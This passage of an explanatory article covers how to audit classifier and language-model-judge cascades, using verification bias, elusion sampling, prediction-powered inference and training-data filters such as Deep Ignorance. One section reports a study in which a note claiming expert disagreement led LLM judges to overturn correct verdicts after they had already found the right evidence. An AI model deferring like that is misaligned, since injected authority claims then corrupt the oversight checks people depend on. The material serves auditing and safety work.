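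Asking for probabilities helped further. With the known images at 20%, combining nine yes-or-no answers per image missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Combining nine probability estimates, after recalibrating both the individual estimates and their average on the known images, missed about 9% and raised false alarms on about 3% of non-cancerous images. This would be expensive in an audit with $4 reviews. Each document would cost $54, with $36 for the nine judgements and $18 for the known items.

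### Reviewers who lean on the machine's flag

Reviewers who can see a classifier's verdict may rely on it too heavily, a problem known as automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes between following a tool's incorrect advice and missing problems the tool did not flag. In an audit, the first error leads reviewers to confirm false alarms, and the second leads them to pass defects that the classifier scored low.

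*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), incorrect prompts from detection software have also made readers miss cancers they had caught unaided.

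The size of the effect varies. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites a randomised study in which biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by only 11.3%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

Language-model judges can be swayed in a similar way. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four judges that could run code or query databases to check an AI agent's work. They compared each judge's verdict without a note to its verdict with a note claiming that a domain expert had already reached the opposite conclusion. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. When the two Claude judges changed a correct verdict, they had usually found the right evidence and stated the right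 conclusion before deferring to the note.

Instructing Claude Sonnet 4.6 not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced the share of correct verdicts overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts corrected from 30% to 12%. By these figures, a note that contradicts the judge helps overall only if the judge is wrong in more than 37.5% of such disagreements, or 29% with the instruction. The effect may be smaller in a real cascade, because Sonnet gave less weight to a note from an earlier language-model judge than to one from an expert. The safer default is to hide the first tier's verdict from the judge.

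### What blind reviews and seeded defects cost

*Trusting the Tool* notes that people rely on AI less if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. Hiding the score is easy, but reviewers in a one-sided cascade still know that a machine flagged every document they receive. If the auditor mixed 1,000 random cleared documents with the 3,000 flagged ones, reviewers could infer less from receiving a document. The extra reviews would cost $4,000 and probably find no defects, but the auditor could also use them to check the cleared documents.

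A second reviewer who hasn't seen the first verdict can catch missed defects and false accusations. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people independently reviewed 60 test cases from a language-model application and agreed on 83.3% of them. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.359 because they would have agreed on about 74% by chance. In the illustrative audit, a second review of all 3,000 documents would cost $12,000. If reviewers disagreed as often as in that study, a third opinion on the 500 disagreements would add $2,000. A second review of 300 random documents would cost $1,200 and show whether disagreement was common enough to justify a second review of all of them.

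The auditor can measure reviewers' misses more directly by seeding the queue with documents already known to be defective and counting how many the reviewers catch. Reviewing 100 seeded documents costs $400. If reviewers catch 80, their true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. That estimate is precise enough to set the review threshold, which would be between about 1.1% and 1.4%, but it is less precise for estimating the illustrative audit's recall, which could be from 61% to 75%.

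Seeds have to be as hard to spot as real defects, or reviewers will catch a higher share of seeds than of real defects. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tests an AI reviewer on financial summaries, plants realistic mistakes such as a figure from the wrong period, a figure from another company or a number with two digits swapped. It also measures effort by counting the figures the reviewer looks up. Because seeds make defects more common in the queue, reviewers may be less alert once the auditor stops adding them.

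Reviewers can catch far fewer than 80% of defects. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. If reviewers caught 30% of defects, the illustrative audit's recall would be about 26%, and perfect automated tiers could raise it only to 30%.

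## Estimating what the cascade missed

The recall figures for the illustrative audit depend on the total number of defects in the collection, 2,000, which a real auditor would not know. The auditor would have 3,000 reviewed documents, 1,710 of them confirmed as defective, and 997,000 unreviewed documents. The classifier's recall, calculated from the reviewed documents alone, would be 100% instead of its true 90%, because reviewers saw only documents that the classifier had flagged.

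### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem partial verification bias. Most patients with an abnormal screening result go on to have a biopsy and most with a normal result do not, so the cancers that the screening missed rarely appear in the data. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients:

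| Imaging result | Patients | Biopsied | Diseased among those biopsied | Estimated diseased in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the biopsied patients, imaging caught 50 of 55 cases, a recall of 91%. The last column applies each group's disease rate to everyone in that group, and recall drops to 67 out of 117, or 57%. This is the Begg and Greenes correction. For an audit, it is

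recall = n₁p₁ / (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flagged and cleared items, and p₁ and p₂ are the defect rates among the reviewed items in each group.

The correction assumes that, within each group, the choice of items to review did not depend on whether they were defective. Reviewing a random sample of each group satisfies this assumption, but reviewing documents that users complained about does not. If five out of 100 such documents were defective, the formula would apply that 5% rate to all 950,000 documents that the classifier cleared and estimate 47,500 defects.

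Precision is easier to measure than recall. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a test's predictive values, which include its precision, stay unbiased if the test result alone determines who gets follow-up testing.

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) extends the correction to three screening tests by treating each combination of results as a separate group. It recommends verifying a random share of the people who test negative, but in its own prostate cancer data, 221 of 403 men tested negative on all three tests and only one of them had a biopsy. He had it because separate software had found a suspicious area on his scan. The correction applies his result to the other 220, so if he had had cancer, it would have counted all of them as having cancer too.

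Even with a random sample, the estimate is unstable when reviewers find few missed cases. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding two diseased patients with normal scans instead of five would raise the corrected recall from 57% to 77%, and finding one would raise it to 87%. Suppose reviewers in the illustrative audit spent $40,000 reading 10,000 random documents that the classifier had cleared. Leaving aside the judge's misses, the audit's estimated recall would be 90% if they found two defects, 95% if they found one and 100% if they found none. If there were 200 defects among all the cleared documents, the reviewers would have about a 12% chance of finding none in their sample.

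### Elusion samples

Lawyers use the same kind of sample to check searches for evidence. In US litigation, a company may search millions of emails for those relevant to a case, and the other side wants to know what the search missed. An *elusion sample* is a random sample of the documents the search excluded, and the share of relevant documents in it estimates the elusion rate.

In the illustrative audit, the classifier's elusion rate is 200 out of 950,000, or 0.021%. If a sample of n cleared documents contains no defects, the highest elusion rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is about 3/n. *Missing data as data* attributes this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule approximates the Clopper–Pearson bound for such a sample.

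| Reviews, all clean | Cost | Defects that could remain | Chance of a clean sample if 200 remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $4,000 | 2,850 | 81% |
| 3,000 | $12,000 | 950 | 53% |
| 14,250 | $57,000 | 200 | 5% |

A sample of 1,000 will probably contain no defects, but the audit's recall could still be as low as 38%, even before counting the judge's misses. If reviewers catch only 80% of defects, the upper limit of 2,850 defects rises to about 3,560.

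Ruling out more than 200 missed defects would require a sample of 14,250 with no defects in it. Reviewing that sample would cost $57,000, compared with $12,600 for the audit itself, and reviewers would probably find at least one defect, so the test would fail. If 200 defects remained, they would find three on average, and finding three would only narrow the number missed to between about 40 and 585. The sample would have an even chance of containing no defects only if the classifier had missed no more than about 46.

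Many legal teams use samples of about 2,400 documents regardless of prevalence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces this "odd fixation" to the 2,399 documents needed for a margin of error of two percentage points. For 950,000 documents, that margin is 19,000 documents, almost ten times the number of defects in the whole collection. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that samples of this size can reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

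A patent dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL shows how a low elusion rate can mislead. *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, by the court-appointed special master, Favro, reports that Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of 590,706 excluded documents and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. The excluded set later grew to about 660,000 documents, and that rate would imply about 530 relevant documents among them, according to the law firm Sidley's summary of the case. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the true number could be anywhere from about 70 to 2,000. One additional search term turned up 28 more relevant documents, and Favro ordered Deal Genius to review the results of another term.

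Favro mentions 2% as an example of a benchmark below which parties might stop searching. In the illustrative audit, clearing every document unread would give an elusion rate of 0.2% and easily pass. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, give the formula that connects the two measures when reviewers make no mistakes:

elusion rate = prevalence × (1 − recall) / (1 − share of items reviewed)

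An elusion rate of 0.1% means a recall of at least 99% when prevalence is 10%, but only about 50% when prevalence is 0.2% and reviewers read 0.3% of the items. An auditor should therefore report the estimated number of missed defects next to the number found.

An elusion sample also has to cover every point where the cascade can lose a defect. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the unread documents can overestimate recall, because reviewers also reject relevant documents they have read. In *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2020) propose sampling 1,600 documents that the software excluded, 400 that reviewers rejected and 400 that reviewers accepted. The auditor then shuffles the samples together for an independent reviewer who does not know which group each document came from. In the illustrative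 audit, the 47,000 documents that the judge cleared need their own sample. Their defect rate is 0.19%, about nine times the rate among the documents that the classifier cleared.

### Sampling by score

If a classifier ranks documents well, its scores can help an auditor find the defects it missed. Suppose it missed 200 defects, and 150 of them are among the 50,000 cleared documents with the highest scores. A review of 1,000 random documents from that group should find about three defects on average, compared with 0.2 for a random sample of the same size from all the cleared documents. But reviewing only the high-scoring group would provide no information about the 50 defects among the other 900,000.

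*Neyman allocation* divides the reviews between groups to make the estimate as precise as possible. If every review costs the same, each group's share of the reviews should be proportional to

(number of items in the group) × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the group's defect rate.

| Cleared documents | Number | Defects | Number × √(p(1 − p)) | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 50,000 | 150 | 2,735 | 29% |
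| The rest | 900,000 | 50 | 6,708 | 71% |

The high-scoring group gets 29% of the reviews although it has 5% of the documents. With 10,000 reviews, the standard error of the estimated number of missed defects is 94, compared with 138 for simple random sampling, which would need more than twice as many reviews to reach 94. When defects are rare, the formula makes each document's sampling probability roughly proportional to the square root of its defect probability, which is why SUPG uses square-root weights.

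As with SUPG, the auditor then has to correct for the uneven sampling. *Inverse-probability weighting* does this by dividing each defect by the chance that its document had of being in the sample. Suppose the auditor reads 2,500 documents from the high-scoring group and 7,500 from the rest, which is close to the best split. Each defect found then represents 20 documents in the first group and 120 in the second. If reviewers find seven defects in the first group and one in the second, the estimate is

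7 × 20 + 1 × 120 = 260 missed defects

If reviewers find eight defects in the first group and none in the second, the estimate is 160. By the rule of three, the low-scoring group could still contain up to about 360 defects among its 900,000 documents, even after 7,500 clean reviews. A standard error calculated from the sample would omit this uncertainty, because the sample from that group shows no variation.

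The auditor has to guess the defect rates before drawing the sample, usually from calibrated scores or a small pilot. If the pilot finds no defects in a group, the formula assigns that group no reviews, so every group needs a minimum number.

### Combining model labels with human ones

A language-model judge can label far more items than people can, but its errors would bias any defect rate calculated from its labels alone. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small human-labelled sample to remove the bias:

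estimate = (model's defect rate on all items) + (average of human label − model label on the sample)

Each label is 1 for a defect and 0 for a sound item. Suppose an auditor wants to know how many of 100,000 graded answers have the wrong grade. A judge labels all of them, and people check a random 1,000 and find that 80 have the wrong grade.

| Judge | Share of all answers flagged | False alarms in the sample | Misses in the sample | Correction | Estimate and 95% margin |
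|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 8% ± 1.7 points |
| Good | 10% | 30 | 10 | −2 points | 8% ± 1.2 points |
| Poor | 20% | 160 | 40 | −12 points | 8% ± 2.7 points |

The poor judge flags far too many answers, but the auditor can use the sample to measure the excess and correct for it, so the estimate is still 8%. The margin is wider because the correction averages the differences between human and model labels, and those differences vary more when the judge makes more mistakes. In this example, the auditor would do better to ignore the poor judge. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) describes a refinement called PPI++, which gives the model's labels less weight when their quality is low. With a weight of 0.15 in both parts of the formula, the poor judge's margin would be about 1.6 points.

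*Active statistical inference* also uses the model to choose which items people label. In the version that Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, propose, each item has its own probability π of human review, and the estimate is the average over all items of

model label + (human label − model label) / π

with the second term counted only for items that a person reads. The estimate is unbiased for any set of probabilities above zero. It is most precise when π is proportional to the typical size of the model's error on similar items. This is the Neyman rule again, with the model's errors replacing the variation among the items. Prediction-powered inference is the special case in which every item has the same π. Zrnic and Candès report that their method can match the accuracy of ordinary random sampling with over 80% fewer labels.

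That saving depends on the model being uncertain where it is wrong. If it is confident about an item but wrong, the item's chance of review, π, is tiny, and the rare sample that includes it shifts the estimate a long way. In one comparison in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025), active sampling was much less precise than uniform sampling. Zrnic and Candès reduce the risk by mixing in uniform sampling. If people can label 1% of the items and the auditor assigns half of that budget at random, every item has at least a 0.5% chance of review, so no error counts more than 200 times. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) uses the model's uncertainty scores to learn a smoother sampling rule designed to give the most precise estimate. These safeguards matter most when the uncertainty comes from a language model's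 stated confidence, which in Shen's tests was high whether or not the answers were right.

When defects are rare, a judge's false alarms can make the estimate less precise. Suppose a judge reads the 950,000 documents that the classifier cleared, catches 160 of the 200 defects, and wrongly flags 0.5% of the sound documents. Its roughly 4,750 false alarms would far outnumber the defects. Using its yes-or-no labels in the formula above with a uniform human sample would therefore make the interval almost five times as wide as leaving the judge out. Running the judge and reviewing everything it flagged would still find 160 defects for about $29,000, which is worthwhile if each missed defect costs $400.

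An older method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, estimates prevalence from a screen's flag rate and its error rates:

prevalence = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

*SALUS* (2026) automatically audits benchmarks that test whether models can turn questions into database queries. It measures its own error rates on 200 random tasks from each benchmark. After correcting for these rates, it estimates that about 37% of the tasks in the November 2025 version of the BIRD benchmark contain annotation errors, with a 95% interval from 30% to 43%.

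This correction is much less reliable when defects are rare. The illustrative classifier flags 5% of all documents and 4.83% of the sound ones, which gives the correct prevalence of 0.2%. If the auditor measured the false alarm rate as 4.7% instead of 4.83%, the estimate would rise to 0.35%. Measuring the rate on a sample of 10,000 sound documents could easily produce an error of that size.

### Capture–recapture with two screens

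If two screens search the same collection, the overlap between their finds gives another estimate of what both missed. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) attributes the method to Pólya, who applied it to two proofreaders. If one finds a errors, the other finds b, and c of the errors are the same, the total is roughly

ab / c

Suppose screen A finds 1,200 defects and screen B finds 1,000, including 600 of A's. B found half of A's defects, so it probably found half of all defects, which puts the total at 2,000.

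This reasoning requires the screens to be independent, meaning that B is equally likely to find a defect whether or not A has found it. In the table, the true total is always 2,000.

| Relationship between the screens | A finds | B finds | Both find | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,200 | 1,000 | 600 | 2,000 |
| 500 defects are invisible to both | 1,200 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,500 |
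| Each is better at different kinds of defect | 1,200 | 1,000 | 400 | 3,000 |

In the second row, the screens are independent on the 1,500 defects they can detect, and the estimate leaves out the other 500. Language models tend to miss the same defects. For example, the three low-priced judges almost always repeated Jev's most confident errors. An estimate from two such screens is therefore likely to be too low.

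The classifier and judge in a one-sided cascade cannot serve as the two screens as they stand, because the judge sees only what the classifier flagged. The classifier has already found every defect the judge finds, so b equals c and the formula returns a, the number the classifier found. Both would have to search the same documents independently, and reviewers would have to check every document that either one flagged. For a random sample of 100,000 documents from the illustrative collection, these reviews would cost about $30,000 if the judge wrongly flagged 2.7% of the sound documents.

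With more than two searches, the auditor can use Chao's estimator. In its simplest form, it squares the number of defects found exactly once and divides by twice the number found exactly twice. If 300 defects turned up once and 150 turned up twice, the estimate is 300 missed defects. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies the method to deciding when reviewers can stop searching. A cautious version has them continue until they would meet the recall target even if the number of relevant documents were at the upper end of its 95% interval. In simulations, it matched the recall of some earlier methods with less work. Every version leaves out defects that none of the searches can find.

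### Checks on a running cascade

Some cascades run continuously, for example on new training documents or each week's agent transcripts. The easiest check is to track the deferral rate. If the classifier receives 50,000 documents a week and normally defers 5%, the number of deferrals should vary by chance between about 2,400 and 2,600. A week with 2,200 deferrals needs investigating because, as in the tests with degraded images, a lower rate could mean that the classifier is missing more defects.

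The distribution of scores can show what changed. If the drop comes from one source, or if many documents now score just below the threshold, the auditor knows which documents to sample. These checks don't need labels, but they can't detect a new kind of defect that scores the same as ordinary documents.

Small, regular samples of cleared documents can reveal a rise in the elusion rate. A weekly sample of 250 random cleared documents costs $1,000 to read. If a change in the data raised the elusion rate to 1%, the next week's sample would have a 92% chance of containing a defect. If the rate rose only to 0.1%, the chance would be 22% a week, and finding the first defect would take four or five weeks on average. A year of clean samples would put an upper bound of about 0.023% on the average elusion rate, provided the auditor drew them in proportion to each week's volume.

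Results from before a change are weak evidence about the cascade after it. Gulati and Wunder recommend retesting a score whenever the model, the data or the way the model runs changes. They trained small classifiers on language models' internal activations to predict which maths answers were wrong. A classifier trained on one set of problems and applied to another ranked errors less well than one trained on the new set, for every model and in both directions. Numerical precision and the length limit on answers changed along with the problems, so the cause is unclear, but real updates also often change several things at once.

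Replacing a model with an equally accurate one can also change which items reach reviewers. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) trained copies of the same language model with different random seeds and kept 100 with similar error rates. Their system sent a prediction to a person if it was close to the decision boundary or changed easily when they slightly altered the input. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, a single model left about 40% of its errors unreviewed on average. Averaging three models reduced this to about 25%, and averaging all 100 reduced it to about 15%, although people then had to check more correct predictions. When the first tier takes little compute, more stable decisions may justify running three copies.

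Before switching models, the auditor can run both on the same documents and sample the ones they disagree on. Suppose the old and new classifiers each flag 50,000 documents and catch 1,800 of the 2,000 defects, but both flag only 35,000 of the same documents. If their misses are independent, the 15,000 documents that only the old model flagged contain 180 defects, a rate of 1.2%. Reading 500 of them would cost $2,000 and find about six. The auditor could also keep both models and send the judge anything that either one flags, which would raise the first tier's recall to 99% but give the judge 65,000 documents instead of 50,000. Only an elusion sample could reveal the 20 defects that both models miss.

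## Cascades applied to training data

Developers who filter training data rarely pay people to check what their classifiers flag, because deleting a good document by mistake usually does little harm. Skipping this review saves what was most of the cost of the illustrative audit, but a developer who wants to know the filter's precision or recall then has to pay for labels separately.

### The Deep Ignorance filter

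O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe one such filter in unusual detail in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted to train a language model that anyone could download and modify, but that knew little about making biological weapons. The defect they looked for was "biothreat proxy knowledge", biology that is fairly harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. Their main examples were 24,453 research papers collected by the creators of WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of this knowledge.

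The first tier is a blocklist of 6,178 terms. The researchers had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract technical terms from 15,231 of the papers and then confirm that each was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled biology papers were in the defective ones. The blocklist clears any document that contains fewer than two of these terms and escalates the rest to ModernBERT, a small text classifier, which makes the final decision.

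The filter ran on a main collection of 410 million web pages for pretraining and a second of 89 million documents for "annealing", a shorter final phase of training with more scientific text.

| | Pretraining | Annealing |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the blocklist | 91.58% | 90.64% |
| Removed if the blocklist decides alone | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Removed by both tiers, classifier threshold 0.0105 | Not given | 4.96% |
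| Removed by both tiers, classifier threshold 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

At the lower threshold, the classifier cleared 47% of the annealing documents it received, or about 3.9 million. In the paper's main two-tier example, the model used both tiers only for annealing. The blocklist alone filtered the pretraining data, removing about 34.5 million pages.

The researchers chose a threshold of 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the annealing documents, without stating how they weighed missed defects against wrongful removals. If M and W are the weights of these two errors, as in Chow's rule, and p is the probability that a document is defective, deleting it is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × W. If the classifier's scores were accurate probabilities, a threshold of 0.0105 would therefore imply that M is about 94 times W, while a threshold of 0.5 would imply that they are equal.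 But the scores are probably too high, because about a third of the classifier's training documents were defective and that share is likely to be much lower among the documents it filters. The true ratio is therefore probably above 94.

### What the filter cost

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the full two-tier filter, applied to both collections, used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The main two-tier model needed only 0.61%, because the classifier did not run on its pretraining data. The 0.83% breaks down as follows:

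| Job | Share of training computation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B "distillation", listed separately from synthetic data | 0.14% |
| Writing synthetic examples to train the classifier | 0.42% |
| Training the classifier | 0.02% |
| Running it on escalated pretraining documents | 0.22% |
| Running it on escalated annealing documents | 0.02% |

Preparing the classifier took about 70% of the computation, and running it took the other 30%. Without the blocklist, the classifier would have had to process every pretraining document, which would have taken roughly 2.6% of training computation, assuming the escalated documents were of average length. The blocklist needs only text searches on ordinary processors, so it easily passes the break-even test.

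The filtering run took about 1.5 days on 80 graphics processors, or 2,880 processor-hours, while training one model took about 15,600. Filtering therefore used 18% as much processor time as training, but less than 1% as much computation. On these figures, the processors did less than a twentieth as much computation per hour as they did during training. A developer who rents processors by the hour would pay much more than 0.83% of the training cost for filtering, unless they found a way to keep the processors busier.

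Filtering should take a smaller share of training computation for larger models, because the classifier's computation per token (a word or part of a word) doesn't depend on the size of the model being trained. For example, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that uses 23.4 billion parameters at a time and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Running the Deep Ignorance classifier at the same rate on that much text would take about 0.1% of the computation needed to train such a model. This calculation uses only Beam's size and does not describe Beam's own filters.

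### A recall figure that omits cleared web pages

The labels for training and testing the filter came from three places. The creators of WMDP-Bio had already sorted research papers into defective and general biology. A Llama model rewrote many of these papers as lectures, exams and articles, to make the examples more varied. Llama 3.3 70B also labelled about 75,000 web pages. O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist with and without these web pages:

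| Test set | Documents | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and rewritten papers | 22,666 | 58.3% | 98.0% |
| The same, plus web pages | 30,330 | 44.0% | 98.2% |

The 98% recall doesn't apply to web pages. The researchers took their labelled web pages from those that the blocklist had already escalated, so the test included none that it had cleared, and it was bound to catch every defective one. The table confirms this, because the change between its two rows implies that the blocklist flagged all 7,664 added web pages, sound and defective alike. This is the verification bias described earlier, and it affects the largest part of the training data.

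The web labels are more useful for estimating precision. Llama labeled about 11% of the 75,000 escalated pages as defective. If those pages are typical, the blocklist removed about 3.9 million defective pages and 30.6 million sound ones from the pretraining data. The true number of defective pages may be lower, because the prompt instructed Llama to label borderline cases as defective.

The number of defective pages left in the data depends on the blocklist's recall on web text. The blocklist would have missed about 80,000 pages at 98% recall and about a million at 80%. Llama could have labelled an elusion sample of 75,000 pages to distinguish between these cases, since the sample would have contained about 16 defective pages in the first case and about 200 in the second. Experts would have needed to check the pages Llama flagged, because some would have been false alarms. If Llama had flagged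 350 pages, checking them at $20 each would have cost $7,000, compared with $476,000 for the researchers' computing contract, which covered all their pretraining runs.

The paper gives no precision or recall for ModernBERT. O'Brien and colleagues say they did not measure either filter on the real training data because labelling enough of it would be difficult. They read a random selection of the documents removed by the two tiers and found many that had nothing to do with weapons, including a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an article about a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. Translation exercises were another likely source of false alarms, because the classifier was trained only on English. The paper reports no similar check of the cleared documents.

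### What the trained models show

O'Brien and colleagues assessed recall indirectly, by training models on the filtered data and testing them on two versions of the WMDP-Bio knowledge benchmark. One version is multiple choice and leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other never presents the options together, and counts the option with the highest probability, after adjusting for length, as the model's answer. Guessing would score 25% on either version.

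| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Multiple choice | Options hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Both tiers | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both tiers | Both tiers | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Both tiers | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

All four filters clearly reduced the model's knowledge of the target topics, but the differences among them are too small to show which works best. The multiple-choice test has 868 questions, so a score near 35% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the researchers trained only one model with each combination.

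Adding the second tier when filtering the annealing data seems to improve general knowledge, raising the score from 55.5% to 57.9% when the blocklist filtered the pretraining data. Most of that gain comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. In a separate experiment, extra training on multiple-choice questions raised LAMBADA scores by 8 to 10 points, so the 7-point LAMBADA gain may have little to do with the filter. A stronger reason to use the second tier is that it saves millions of documents from removal with no measurable loss of protection.

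O'Brien and colleagues argue that the near-chance scores suggest high recall. The scores do rule out a filter that misses most of the relevant text, but they aren't precise enough to show whether recall was 98% or, say, 85%. If a fact appears in 40 documents, a filter with 85% recall leaves six of them, and a model of this size may learn no more from six mentions than from none. Even the unfiltered model scored only 11 to 18 points above chance, so partial failures of the filter would be hard to detect.

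The test and the filter also draw on some of the same papers, because the blocklist's terms came from a set that includes the papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions. If the filter missed a related topic with a different vocabulary, the test would probably miss it too. *DETER* (2026), which studies ways to keep medical knowledge out of a model, acknowledges a similar problem. The classifier that selected its training data also defined some of its evaluation sets, so those sets may miss the same material the classifier missed. The paper adds outside medical texts and benchmarks as a partial remedy.

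A larger model might learn from the documents that this one could not use, though the limited evidence so far suggests otherwise. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Rathi and Radford found that filtering reduced performance on the filtered subject more in larger models. But their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for models hundreds of times that size.

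O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant text, far more than models protected by other methods could withstand. This is good evidence that the knowledge was absent rather than hidden. It is weaker evidence that the filter had high recall, because the filter could have missed a few thousand documents that taught the models too little to matter.

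The result also depends on the measure. In *DETER*, the largest filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. A field's style and vocabulary are much easier to learn than the specific facts that WMDP-Bio tests, which may explain much of the difference.

### Taking the higher of two scores

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) runs two classifiers on the same text and keeps the higher score. One is Qwen 2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and the other is a much smaller classifier. Both score documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) for profanity, hate speech, dangerous advice and many other kinds of unsafe content.

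Taking the maximum flags a document if any one score is high, whereas a one-sided cascade flags it only if every tier does. The table applies both rules to the classifier and judge from the illustrative audit, assuming that their errors are independent and that the judge's error rates are the same for all documents.

| Rule | Defects caught, out of 2,000 | Sound documents flagged | Documents the judge reads |
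|---|---|---|---|
| Both must flag the document | 1,710 | 1,290 | 50,000 |
| Either may flag it | 1,990 | About 74,000 | 1,000,000 |

The maximum catches almost every defective document, but it flags 57 times as many sound documents and its judge calls cost 20 times as much. If people had to confirm every flag, the reviews would cost about $300,000. The auditor could skip the judge for documents that the classifier has already flagged, but when defects are rare this saves only 5% of the calls. In practice, the gain in recall would also be smaller, because the classifier and the judge would miss some of the same defects.

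The rule is more attractive in *Safety Pretraining* because a false alarm does less harm there. Maini and colleagues rewrite documents that score 1 to 3 in a more careful, educational style, and turn those that score 4 or 5 into examples of refusing a harmful request. A harmless page that scores 2 therefore stays in the data in a slightly stilted form.

The computation required is much harder to dismiss. Reading one token with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 billion operations, while training the paper's 1.7-billion-parameter model on that token takes about 10 billion. If the researchers scored all their text in full with Qwen, scoring it took more computation than training on it once. A developer training a much larger model, or several models on the same data, could justify this more easily.

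The labels came from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, although one passage describes them as "expert-annotated". Maini and colleagues held back some of the labelled web pages to test their classifiers. Unlike the pages in the *Deep Ignorance* test, these did not have to pass a first filter, so this test can reveal harmful pages that the classifiers would miss. It still measures agreement with GPT-4o-mini, so a harmful page that all three models label as safe would count as a success.

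The paper's confusion matrices show that the combined score is stricter than the small classifier alone and gives more safe pages a score above 0. Some of the other models tested were far too strict. One gave a page of kindergarten Christmas worksheets a score of 3 for "illegal activity".

Maini and colleagues also checked the cleared text by counting phrases linked to violence, fraud and other harms in each part of the data. Parts with lower scores contained fewer such phrases. This check takes little compute and covers a lot of text, but a news report can contain the same phrases as a threat, and a harmful page can contain none of them.

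Results from models trained on this data can be misleading about how well the filter worked. After safety training and then some ordinary training on maths problems, a model that had learned from unfiltered data complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while a model that had seen only documents with a score of 0 complied with 43.8%. The researchers attribute the higher rate to the second model's lack of exposure to harmful text, without which it did not learn how to respond to it, rather than to a failure of the filter. Adding the rewritten documents reduced the rate to 33.6%, and adding refusals and moral lessons reduced it to 20.0%.

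O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for knowledge, which a model must learn from particular documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. If they are right, a filter with perfect recall could lower a model's score on a knowledge test and still make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Neither the test score nor the compliance rate can replace a count of the defects left in the data.

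### What laboratories disclose

The largest AI companies publish far less about their filters. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed public statements in 2025 and found that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content out of pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method, or how they judged the result.

Without those details, an outsider cannot estimate recall even roughly. A company that removes 1% of its documents may have caught nearly all the dangerous ones or only a third. Companies have a reason to keep some details private, since a full blocklist could point readers towards dangerous topics. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had removed, although they released their code and models and printed 100 of their blocked terms. But publishing the share of documents that each tier clears, and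 the number of defects in a random sample of the cleared documents, would not help a weapon-maker.

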